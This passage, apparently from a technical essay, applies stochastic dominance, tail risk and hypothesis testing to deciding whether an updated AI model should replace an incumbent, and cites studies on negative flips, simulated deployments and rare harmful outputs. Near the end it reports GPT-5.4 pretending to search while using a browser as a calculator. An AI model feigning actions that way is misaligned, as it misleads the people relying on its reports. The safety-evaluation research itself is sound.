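The mathematics behind this is a coupling theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (Colonius, 2015) gives an elementary account. A coupling of two distributions is a way of drawing a pair of scores, X and Y, so that X has the first distribution and Y has the second. By the theorem, the candidate dominates exactly when some coupling makes the candidate's score Y at least as high as the incumbent's score X with probability 1.

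Let p be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let X and Y be the p-quantiles of the incumbent's and candidate's score distributions. If the candidate dominates, Y is at least X for every p. Conversely, if Y is never below X, then X is at or below a threshold whenever Y is. The candidate is therefore no more likely than the incumbent to score at or below any threshold, so it dominates.

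The theorem guarantees that some pairing leaves nobody worse off, but that pairing may not be the one that occurs. There are six ways to assign the candidate's three scores to the three users. One leaves nobody worse off, four leave one user worse off, and one, the assignment in the example, leaves two worse off. Colonius makes a similar point about psychology experiments. Nobody can observe the same trial under two conditions, so the choice of coupling is to some extent arbitrary.

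The theorem also covers outcomes without a single score. According to *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024), dominance, the condition on expected utilities and the existence of such a coupling are still equivalent when outcomes are only partially ordered. An operator who grades helpfulness and safety separately could therefore define dominance without combining the two grades. The definition would replace thresholds with every set of outcomes that, for each outcome it contains, also contains every better one.

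### How many people could lose

An A/B test can't settle how many users an update harms, because each user sees only one version. If half of all users click on a link under both versions, the update may have changed nothing. It may also have gained every click from people who would not have clicked before and lost every click from those who would have. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people made worse off. Given only the two distributions, the share is at least the largest value, over all thresholds y, of

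P(candidate's score < y) − P(incumbent's score ≤ y),

and at most 1 plus the smallest value of the same expression. For the three users, these limits are 0 and two thirds.

Candidate C could give worse results than the incumbent on anywhere from 0 to 38% of tasks. At 38%, C would do worse on all of the 30% of tasks that the incumbent does excellently, and another 8% would drop from adequate to useless or worse. C would still dominate, because results on the other 62% would make up for these losses in the distribution. C's serious harms could also all fall on tasks that the incumbent handles safely, so although its rate of serious harm is no higher than the incumbent's, it may harm entirely different people.

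When dominance fails, by contrast, some losses are certain. A makes at least 0.2% of tasks worse and B at least 5%, however the scores pair up. Kallus shows that data about the users can narrow the limits, because we can do the same calculation within each group of similar users and then average the results.

### Negative flips in language models

In offline testing, a developer can give both models the same items and see which results get worse. Researchers call an item a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. When every answer is either right or wrong, accuracy determines the whole distribution of scores. Any gain in accuracy therefore gives the new model first-order dominance over the old one, even if the update also causes negative flips.

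In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers before | Of those, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
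| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28.3%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |

Even the update that gained 14 points lost about a quarter of the answers that had been right. The models had to answer without working through the problem. On grade-school math problems, where they wrote out their reasoning, all five updates raised accuracy but lost between 2.6% and 23.6% of the answers that had been right.

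More recent commercial models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares language models' grades of how well passages answer search queries with human assessors' grades. It keeps the prompt the same when the model changes. With the simpler of its two prompts, going from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 turned 5.7% of all grades from right to wrong, although overall agreement with the assessors rose on both datasets. The figure was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which came out within months of each other. It was 28.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, but overall agreement also fell sharply, so a comparison of averages would have revealed the problem.

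Some flips reflect only small changes in a model's behavior. Sheng and Lu took one answer per model and always chose the most probable next token, so a slight shift in probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) instead drew ten answers per question from each model and counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded the estimated measurement error. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of the questions improved by this measure and 12.7% got worse. Cacioli shuffled the version labels and found that chance alone could produce that many deteriorations. Still, the median shift among the changed questions was nine answers in ten, which is hard to explain by sampling noise.

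Developers can reduce negative flips, but not reliably. *MUSCLE* (2024) adds training to keep a new model compatible with the old one. This cut the rate of negative flips by 40% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1–5% for updates with a large gap in performance. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of items back to the old model, using the best signal from comparing the two models to choose them. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points in the three cases they examined. The gains were small or absent because the old model got some items wrong that the new one would have got right.

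A rule that allowed no negative flips would have rejected every update in the table, including Gemma's. Losses matter more when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Cacioli found that Qwen 3 had more gains than losses in economics, physics and psychology, but more losses than gains in law. A law firm would have had reason to keep the old version, even though the new one dominated on the pooled questions. An operator can guard against this by requiring dominance for each group or user separately, which is a much stricter condition.

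## Second-order stochastic dominance and aversion to risk

Candidate B fails first-order dominance only because it gives fewer excellent results than the incumbent. It can still meet second-order dominance, a weaker condition under which improvements at low scores can make up for losses at higher scores, but not the reverse.

### Shortfall below every threshold

First-order dominance compares the heights of two distribution functions at each threshold. Second-order dominance compares the areas under them up to that threshold. If F is the incumbent's distribution function, its integrated distribution function is

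F₂(x) = ∫ F(t) dt, from t = −∞ to t = x.

With G₂ defined in the same way for the candidate, the candidate dominates in the second order if

G₂(x) ≤ F₂(x) for every threshold x.

As Ogryczak and Ruszczyński explain in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean–Risk Models* (1997), the area up to x equals E[max(x − S, 0)], the expected shortfall below x. An outcome 30 points below the threshold contributes 30 to the average, and an outcome at or above it contributes nothing. First-order dominance therefore looks at how often a policy misses each target, and second-order dominance at how often and by how much. (In finance, "expected shortfall" often means CVaR, a related but different quantity.)

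When there are only a few possible scores, the integrated functions are straight lines between them, so we only need to compare the functions at those scores, as Abe (2024) notes in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*. The expected shortfalls in the numerical example are below, with the violation in bold.

| Threshold | Incumbent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
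| 50 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 40.1 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 38.1 |

B is 3.5 points ahead by a score of 50 because it has fewer useless results. It loses 2.5 points between 50 and 100 because it has a smaller share of excellent results, but it is still 1.0 ahead, so it passes. C also passes, as does every candidate that dominates in the first order, because a function that is never higher than another can't have a larger area under it. A fails because its shortfall below 0 is three times the incumbent's. Its large advantages at 50 and 100 can't make up for this, since the test must hold at every score.

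### The average over the worst outcomes

An equivalent test uses CVaR at level p, the average over the worst fraction p of outcomes. In *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that a candidate dominates the incumbent in the second order exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every level.

| Worst share of tasks | Incumbent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
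| 0.1% | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 1% | −10 | **−30** | −10 | −10 |
| 5% | −2 | **−6** | 18 | −2 |
| 10% | −1 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| 50% | 39.8 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 41.8 |
| 100% (the mean) | 59.9 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

Two formulas connect the tables. If D(x) is a policy's expected shortfall below x, then

CVaR at level p = the maximum over x of [x − D(x)/p],

D(x) = the maximum over p of p × [x − CVaR at level p].

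The first formula implies that a candidate with a smaller shortfall at every threshold has a higher CVaR at every level. The second formula implies the converse.

Comparing CVaR at a single level is a much weaker test than dominance. An operator who compared only the worst 10% of tasks would accept A, which averages 22 on them against −1, although A causes three times as much serious harm. A has the lower average only when the share of worst tasks compared is between 0.1% and 5.4%. On larger shares, its fewer useless results outweigh the extra harm.

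Tail averages can rank policies when quantiles cannot. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) combined eight automatic metrics into one score and compared language models on 5,000 samples. The models' quantile curves gave no clear order, but their curves of tail averages (CVaR) separated them more clearly. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate but close to last in the dominance-based rankings.

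### Agreement among risk-averse people

In this theory, a person is risk-averse if their utility function is concave, which means that an extra point is worth no more at a high score than at a low one. The central theorem is that the candidate dominates in the second order exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as the current policy's for every non-decreasing, concave utility function. Unlike in the first-order test, the candidate can therefore pass even if someone who would gamble on a better result prefers the current policy.

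To see why, let k₁ be the value of each point between serious harm and a useless result, k₂ the value of each point between useless and adequate, and k₃ the value of each point between adequate and excellent. Concavity means that k₁ ≥ k₂ ≥ k₃, and k₃ can't be negative. The gains in expected utility over the incumbent are then

- A: −0.2(k₁ − k₂) + 2.3(k₂ − k₃) + 7.3k₃
- B: 3.5(k₂ − k₃) + 1.0k₃
- C: 1.0(k₂ − k₃) + 2.0k₃

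The coefficients are the reductions in expected shortfall below 0, 50 and 100. They multiply terms that can't be negative, so a candidate whose expected shortfall is no larger at any threshold can't have a lower expected utility. Conversely, the utility function −max(x − S, 0) is non-decreasing and concave, so if every risk-averse person accepts the candidate, a person with this utility function does too. The candidate's expected shortfall below x is therefore no larger.

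Some people still object to A because concavity puts no upper limit on k₁. The theorem excludes the people who objected to B because, for them, k₃ is larger than k₂. Excluding them is a substantive choice, and an operator whose users need exactly correct computer programs has no reason to make it.

Hadar and Russell, in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, in a separate paper, both proved the theorem in 1969. In *Increasing Risk* (1970), Rothschild and Stiglitz proved a version for distributions with equal means. Stochastic dominance had appeared in some form as early as 1932, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, but economists and others began to use it widely only after these papers.

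### Mean-preserving spreads

Rothschild and Stiglitz defined when one uncertain outcome is riskier than another with the same mean. Their definition uses the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution toward both ends without changing the mean. For example, a policy would become riskier if, without changing its mean, it replaced adequate results on 10% of its tasks with equal numbers of useless and excellent ones.

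Exactly that change, followed by a plain deterioration, turns B into the incumbent:

1. Start with B, which gives 2.9% useless, 72% adequate and 25% excellent results.
2. Move 5% of tasks from adequate to useless and another 5% from adequate to excellent. The shares are now 7.9%, 62% and 30%, and the mean is still 60.9.
3. Move 2% of tasks from adequate to useless. The result is the incumbent's distribution, with a mean of 59.9.

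If a candidate second-order dominates the incumbent, one can turn its distribution of outcomes into the incumbent's, or get as close as one likes, by spreading outcomes out and making some of them worse. Updating to B reverses these steps by improving some useless results and making performance more even. The steps describe only distributions, so they don't identify which tasks change.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three descriptions of greater risk are equivalent when two outcomes have equal means: the riskier outcome has a larger integrated distribution function, every risk-averse person likes it less, and it has the same distribution as the safer outcome plus random noise that averages zero at every score. In step 2, the noise affects about 14% of B's adequate results, each of which becomes excellent or useless with equal probability.

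The part of their proof that used spreads contained an error. They defined a spread as a change to four scores at a time, but according to Abe, Deb and Seo showed in 2011 that such spreads can't always produce the riskier distribution. Spreads over three scores, like the one in step 2, can always produce it, and the three descriptions are still equivalent.

### Rare harm and the choice of scale

No outcome in the example scores above 100, so the expected shortfall below 100 is 100 minus the mean. A candidate that dominates the incumbent in the second order therefore has a mean at least as high. The converse is false, as A shows, so the rule is stricter than a comparison of means.

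Second-order dominance is also as strict as first-order dominance about the worst outcome. Suppose a candidate causes serious harm on 0.101% of tasks, compared with the incumbent's 0.1%, and does excellently on all the others. Its mean is 99.8, nearly 40 points above the incumbent's, but it fails because it causes ten more serious harms per million tasks, and no gain at higher scores can offset them.

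Normal distributions show the same asymmetry. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CVaR at level p is μ − σm(p), where m(p) falls to zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. A normal candidate therefore dominates a normal incumbent exactly when its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger. The candidate N(2, 0.9²), which failed the first-order test against N(0, 1), now passes. But N(1, 1.1²) fails against N(0, 1) because its average is lower over the worst 2 × 10⁻²³ of outcomes, and no operator will ever observe outcomes that rare.

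Second-order dominance gives less protection against harms above the bottom of the scale. Suppose an incumbent causes a catastrophe, scored at −200, on 0.10% of tasks. A candidate causes no catastrophes but causes serious harm, scored at −100, on 0.15% of tasks. Its share of useless results is 0.05 percentage points lower, and nothing else changes. The number of harmful outcomes rises by half, but the candidate still dominates because its expected shortfall below −100 falls from 0.1 to zero and its expected shortfall below 0 falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

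That verdict depends on the distance between the two kinds of harm, and under second-order dominance the distances between other scores matter too. If an excellent result scores 200 instead of 100, the expected shortfall below 200 is 110.1 for the incumbent and 114.1 for B. B's expected shortfall is 3.5 smaller than the incumbent's at a score of 50 but 4 larger at 200, so B fails. It passes only if an excellent result scores at most 120.

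By contrast, changing the score for serious harm doesn't change which of the three candidates pass, as long as serious harm remains the worst outcome. B and C cause serious harm as often as the incumbent, and A fails at any such score. The operator doesn't have to choose an exact score for serious harm, but still has to decide how much better an excellent result is than an adequate one.

Adding a constant to all scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves second-order dominance unchanged. If the candidate already dominates, it still does after any increasing concave transformation, which compresses high scores relative to low ones. Stretching the high scores can destroy dominance, as it does for B. So if a reward model puts responses in the right order but the distances between its scores are arbitrary, the result of a second-order test is also arbitrary, unless the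 candidate dominates in the first order too.

### Mean minus standard deviation

Replacing the whole comparison with one number, such as the mean minus the standard deviation, works for normal distributions, where a dominating candidate has at least as high a mean and no larger a standard deviation. It doesn't work in general, and failures are easy to construct. Nitsure and colleagues call the pairing of mean and standard deviation "ubiquitous" in machine learning, but the economist Karl Borch attacked choice by mean and variance in a 1969 paper. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) traces that paper's reception.

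Suppose an incumbent gives useless results (scored 0) on 90% of tasks and adequate ones (scored 50) on 10%, and a candidate turns all the adequate results into excellent ones (scored 100). No score falls, so the candidate dominates in the first order. The mean rises from 5 to 10, but the standard deviation rises from 15 to 30, so the mean minus the standard deviation falls from −10 to −20. An operator who judges updates by that difference rejects one that could only help, because the standard deviation penalizes unusually good results as much as unusually bad ones.

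The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Candidate A has a higher mean than the incumbent and a slightly lower standard deviation (29.8 compared with 30.4) because it has fewer useless results. It therefore wins no matter how much weight the operator gives to the standard deviation. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking distributions of equal mean by variance is guaranteed to match ranking them by expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic.

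A better measure of risk is the absolute semideviation, a policy's expected shortfall below its mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that if a candidate dominates the incumbent in the second order, its mean minus its semideviation is at least as high as the incumbent's. This also holds if the semideviation is multiplied by any weight between 0 and 1, but it can fail for larger weights. A quick way to rule out dominance is therefore to check whether the candidate's mean minus its semideviation is lower than the incumbent's.

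The mean minus the semideviation is 47.9 for the incumbent and 54.1 for A, but a higher value does not prove that A dominates. Two options can also tie on this measure when one dominates the other. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare an outcome that is 20 or −20 with equal probability to one that is zero 98% of the time, 1,000 with probability 1% and −1,000 with probability 1%. Both have a mean of zero and a semideviation of 10, although the first dominates the second. A single measure can therefore assign the same risk to frequent small losses and rare enormous ones.

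### The highest mean that still dominates

An acceptance rule judges a finished candidate, but a developer can also build the dominance condition into the search for one. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced this kind of problem and illustrated it with investment portfolios. With the incumbent b as the benchmark, the problem is to choose the policy c that maximizes

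E[S_c], subject to E[max(x − S_c, 0)] ≤ E[max(x − S_b, 0)] for every x.

This formulation is the exact form of the instruction "improve the mean, but dominate the incumbent". The incumbent satisfies its own constraint, so keeping it is always permissible. Researchers have since applied the formulation to reinforcement learning.

Among the three candidates, the solution is C, with a mean of 61.9. A wider search might find a better policy. Suppose the developer adds a filter to A that blocks 5% of tasks, and each blocked task counts as a useless result. If the filter catches two thirds of the serious harms and otherwise blocks tasks at random, serious harm falls back to 0.1%. The filtered policy gives 9.5% useless, 52.4% adequate and 38.1% excellent results, and it dominates the incumbent even in the first order. Its mean is about 64, which is three points below A's but keeps more than half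 of A's gain over the incumbent.

The constraint also implies a penalty for harm. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to replace each constraint with a penalty, whose size is called a Lagrange multiplier. This problem has a constraint for every threshold, and Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that the multipliers together form a non-decreasing, concave utility function. Under suitable conditions, a policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the mean score plus this utility. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, describe the result as protection against the worst case, since the solution must be at least as good as the benchmark for every non-decreasing, concave utility function.

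For the original three candidates, the extra utility is a penalty for serious harm. A and C have equal means when a serious harm scores −2,750, because 5.5 / 0.002 = 2,750. If it scores any lower, maximizing the mean selects C, as the dominance constraint does. An operator who adopts the constraint therefore acts as if a serious harm scored −2,750 or lower.

The implied value of avoiding the harm, however, depends on what the operator has to give up, not on any judgment about the harm. If A did excellently on every task where it caused no serious harm, the constraint would still exclude it, and the implied value would rise to 18,850 points. Operators therefore have a strong reason to look at the rejected candidates as well as the chosen one. An operator who would never have agreed to give up that much has learned that the constraint doesn't express their values.

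Solving these problems can take a lot of computation. The standard method, as Dai and colleagues describe it, adds a number of variables that grows with the square of the number of possible scores. Second-order constraints become linear, while first-order constraints require yes-or-no variables, which are usually harder to handle. In *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004) write the second-order constraint in terms of quantiles and find it tractable when all outcomes are equally probable, as they are in a test set where every task counts equally.

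The solution also has to be robust to errors in the estimated distributions. Dentcheva and Römisch, in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models*, prove that small errors change the best attainable value only slightly if some available policy is strictly better than the benchmark at every threshold considered. None of the policies above meets this condition. B, C and the filtered version of A all cause serious harm exactly as often as the incumbent, so overestimating their rate even slightly would make them fail the test.

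## Why full dominance cannot be confirmed from samples

The dominance rules compare true distributions, but an operator has only the scores from a finite number of conversations. Those scores can sometimes show that a candidate doesn't dominate the incumbent. It is much harder to show that the candidate does dominate, and with continuous scores it is impossible unless the operator excludes the extremes of the scale from the comparison.

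### Two null hypotheses

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely were that hypothesis true. Davidson and Duclos (2008) note in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* that most researchers who test for dominance take dominance itself as the null hypothesis. These tests look for a threshold at which the candidate does significantly worse than the incumbent. If they find none, the data don't contradict dominance, but the data don't establish it either. People sometimes read this result as a guarantee of dominance, which Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call "simply wrong".

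Suppose an operator compares candidate A with the incumbent on 1,000 conversations per policy, with one task in each, and treats a failure to reject dominance as a pass. On average, the incumbent causes one serious harm in its 1,000 conversations and A causes three. A standard 5% test at the lowest threshold still passes A in about three quarters of such comparisons. With 100 conversations per policy, A passes almost every time. Under this rule, collecting less data makes bad updates easier to approve.

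The alternative is to take non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it leaves only dominance. To reject it, the operator has to show that the candidate is significantly better at every threshold. Davidson and Duclos illustrate this with a scale of three scores, where dominance depends on the gaps between the two distribution functions at the lowest and middle scores. The operator can establish dominance only if both gaps significantly favor the candidate, and can refute it only if the data lie significantly far from the region where both gaps favor the candidate. If one gap favors the candidate and the other is close to zero, the operator can neither establish nor refute dominance.

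### Why ignoring the data does as well

No useful test of non-dominance exists for continuous scores over their whole range. Among tests with a 5% error rate, none is better at recognizing dominance than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5% of the time. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues report this result, which Berger proved for one sample in 1988 and which extends easily to two.

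Suppose a candidate dominates the incumbent. Now alter it so that, once in a billion conversations, it gets a score so low that the incumbent does that badly less than once in a billion. Such a score always exists when scores are continuous. The altered candidate doesn't dominate, so a valid test can approve it at most 5% of the time. But a sample of 10,000 conversations has only a one in 100,000 chance of including the alteration, so the test can almost never distinguish the two candidates. It can therefore approve the original at most about 5.001% of the time, and making the alteration ever rarer brings this limit down to 5%.

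Davidson and Duclos show how the problem appears in an actual calculation. Suppose that the candidate dominates in the sample and that all scores are different. The lowest score of all then belongs to the incumbent. If there are N incumbent conversations, the share at or below that score is 1/N for the incumbent and zero for the candidate. The t statistic divides this difference by its standard error:

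t = (1/N) / √[(1/N)(1 − 1/N)/N] = √[N/(N − 1)] ≈ 1 + 1/(2N).

A one-sided 5% test needs a t statistic above 1.645. With 100 conversations the value here is 1.005, and with a million it is 1.0000005. More data don't help because the evidence at the lowest score is always a single observation.

Second-order dominance has the same problem. At a threshold just above the lowest score, only one conversation contributes to the incumbent's expected shortfall and none contributes to the candidate's, so the same calculation gives the same t statistic.

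### Discrete scores

This result may not hold on a scale with a few fixed scores, because many conversations can share the lowest score. If the incumbent causes k serious harms in the sample and the candidate causes none, the t statistic at −100 is about √k, which grows with the sample. The argument about rare alterations also fails if the candidate's true rate of serious harm is lower than the incumbent's. For example, if the rates differ by one in ten thousand, an alteration of one in a billion is too small to close the gap.

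Candidate C has no such gap, because it causes serious harm exactly as often as the incumbent. A 5% test of non-dominance will approve C no more than 5% of the time, however many conversations the operator collects. The same is true of B under the second-order rule. An operator who insists on proof of dominance at every threshold can therefore approve only candidates that measurably reduce the rate of the worst outcome. If a candidate halved the rate of serious harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, confirming the reduction would take about 37,000 conversations per policy.

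### Restricted dominance

Davidson and Duclos conclude that, with continuous scores, the only sensible course is to test for restricted dominance, which requires the candidate to be better at every threshold within a chosen range. Their test computes the t statistic at each observed score in the range and takes the smallest. If the smallest exceeds 1.645, the operator can conclude that the candidate dominates over that range. The test needs no correction for the number of thresholds. If dominance fails at one of them, the t statistic there exceeds 1.645 at most about 5% of the time in large samples, and the smallest t statistic can't exceed 1.645 more often than that.

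In small samples, the test declares dominance less often than its significance level allows. In Davidson and Duclos's main simulation, the better distribution was ahead everywhere in the range except at one point, where the two curves touched, so a 5% test should have declared dominance 5% of the time. It did so 0.9% of the time with 64 observations from one distribution and 43 from the other, and 4.4% of the time with 4,096 and 3,067. A bootstrap version came much closer, at 3.3% with the smaller samples and 4.9% with about twice as many observations. It reweights the observations until the two curves just touch, draws artificial samples from the reweighted data, and checks how often their smallest t statistic exceeds the one from the real data.

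Even so, the test had low power. In one setup, the better distribution was ahead by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points at every threshold in the range. With samples of 64 and 43 observations, the bootstrap test detected this in slightly more than 14% of trials. In another setup, where the lead shrank to 2 points at the bottom of the range, matching that detection rate took between 256 and 512 observations from the first distribution. When the two distributions were identical, the test never indicated dominance.

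Davidson's 2008 sequel, also called *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, extends the method to second-order dominance and to correlated samples, such as two policies' scores on the same tasks.

The difficult decision is where the range should start. One option is to use the data to find the lowest starting point from which the test still establishes dominance. Davidson and Duclos tried this with household incomes, using surveys of 49,600 American and 25,000 British households. At the 5% level, they could establish that the British distribution was better only between about $1,550 and $5,700 a year. Even samples this large contained too little information about the very poorest households to establish dominance below that range.

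The other option is to choose the starting point on principle. Davidson and Duclos cite the view that, below some income, everyone is in such difficulty that their exact income doesn't matter. An analyst who accepts this still counts the people below that income but ignores how far below it they are, which Davidson and Duclos admit is "possibly controversial".

For AI policies, the omitted range contains the tail harm that is the main reason for requiring dominance. If the range in the numerical example starts at 0, the rule treats serious harm and useless results alike, as raters do when they record both as "bad", and A passes again. An 80% chance of confirming restricted dominance requires only a little over 400 conversations per policy for A, compared with about 6,700 for C, whose improvements are smaller.

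An operator who scores outcomes on a discrete scale can avoid this by keeping serious harm as a separate category and testing its rate. A similar problem remains within that category, because a bad outcome and a catastrophe each count as one serious harm.

### How many conversations a test of rare harm needs

Let p and q be the two policies' true rates of serious harm, and d the difference that the test has to detect. For rare events, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the number of conversations per policy is about

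n = 6.2 × (p + q) / d².

If the two policies are equally safe, the operator can show that the candidate's rate is not higher by more than a stated margin, but can't prove that the rates are equal. In that case, d is the margin. Allowing a margin is already a small step toward almost dominance.

| What the operator wants to show | True rates | Conversations per policy |
|---|---|---|
| A causes more serious harm | 0.1% and 0.3% | 6,200 |
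| The rate has not risen by more than 0.05 points | 0.1% for both | 49,000 |
| The rate has not risen by more than half | 1 in 100,000 for both | 4.9 million |
| The rate has not risen by more than half | 1 in a million for both | 49 million |

210 conversations per policy were enough to detect A's higher mean. Showing that a candidate is about as safe as the incumbent takes more than 200 times as many conversations, even at a harm rate of one in a thousand.

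In each of the last three rows, the test needs about 49 serious harms from each policy, because it depends on the number of harms observed. If the operator runs the test on real users, a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent will seriously harm about 49 people. This is a strong reason to test offline where possible.

Some designs need less data. If the operator already knows the incumbent's rate precisely from long use, only the candidate needs testing, on about 25,000 conversations instead of 49,000 for each policy. Giving both policies the same tasks can reduce the number further. If the candidate causes serious harm on four fifths of the tasks where the incumbent does, about 9,900 shared tasks are enough, because only tasks where one policy causes serious harm and the other doesn't add noise to the comparison.

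### When no harm has occurred

A test will often produce no serious harm. If n independent conversations contain none, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n, because a policy with that rate would get through n conversations without a serious harm only 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

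To show that a candidate's rate of serious harm is below 0.1%, an operator needs 3,000 conversations without one. But a candidate with a true rate of 0.1%, the same as the incumbent's, would fail this test 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 0.007%, a thirteenth of the limit.

The rule can also mislead an operator who compares two policies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may reach incoherent conclusions by mixing the rule with other methods. For example, suppose that in 1,000 conversations each, the candidate causes no harm and the incumbent causes harm once. The rule assigns the candidate a rate of 0.3%, while the usual estimate for the incumbent is 0.1%, so the candidate looks three times as dangerous even though it caused less harm.

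### Simulated deployments and targeted sampling

Large developers can collect more data than most of these examples assume. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and has a candidate model write the next response. An automated grader then counts the violations. Across three model updates and nine kinds of prohibited content, the simulations correctly predicted whether a violation would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, including 12 of the 13 in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

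A dominance rule needs this kind of directional accuracy, but the errors in size were sometimes large. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of GPT-5.4 using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual figure was 35.2. Most of this error appears to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not remove.

Even large samples cannot reliably reveal the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues calculate that their audit of about 700,000 responses from actual use could reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of responses, or about one in 35,000. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

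Sampling more heavily where failures are likely can reduce the number of model runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that it takes about 10 million random samples to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. But they found that failures on templated math problems cluster. On one template, 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it matched the precision of random sampling with 1/156 as many model runs. The problems came from a fully specified set of about 100,000 variants per template, but nobody can list all the requests that users will make.

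Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a single request. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and reweight the responses much as Thomas and colleagues reweight logged data. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models.

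Their results also show that testing one response per request can be misleading. When each model gave its single most predictable response to 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% and Qwen to 64%. Wording also mattered. For another model, Phi-4, rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate among users, who will phrase the request in many ways.

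### Extrapolating to behavior nobody has seen

Another approach is to estimate the tail from its less extreme part. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given harmful behavior. Even queries that a model nearly always refuses have a small elicitation probability, so a developer can learn from them before anything goes wrong. The method has three steps:

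1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave under fairly general conditions. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

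A factor of ten is useful for a warning but too coarse for most acceptance decisions, since A's rate of serious harm is only three times the incumbent's. In a test closer to a comparison of two policies, Jones and colleagues also forecast which of two models would, for the same budget, write the query most likely to elicit harmful information. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100.

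Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work toward the tail in stages instead of extrapolating to it. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, create variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach outcomes with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so Eshra and colleagues caution against reading the results as rates in actual use. An operator could still use the same prompts to compare an incumbent with a candidate, but the estimated probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were generated.

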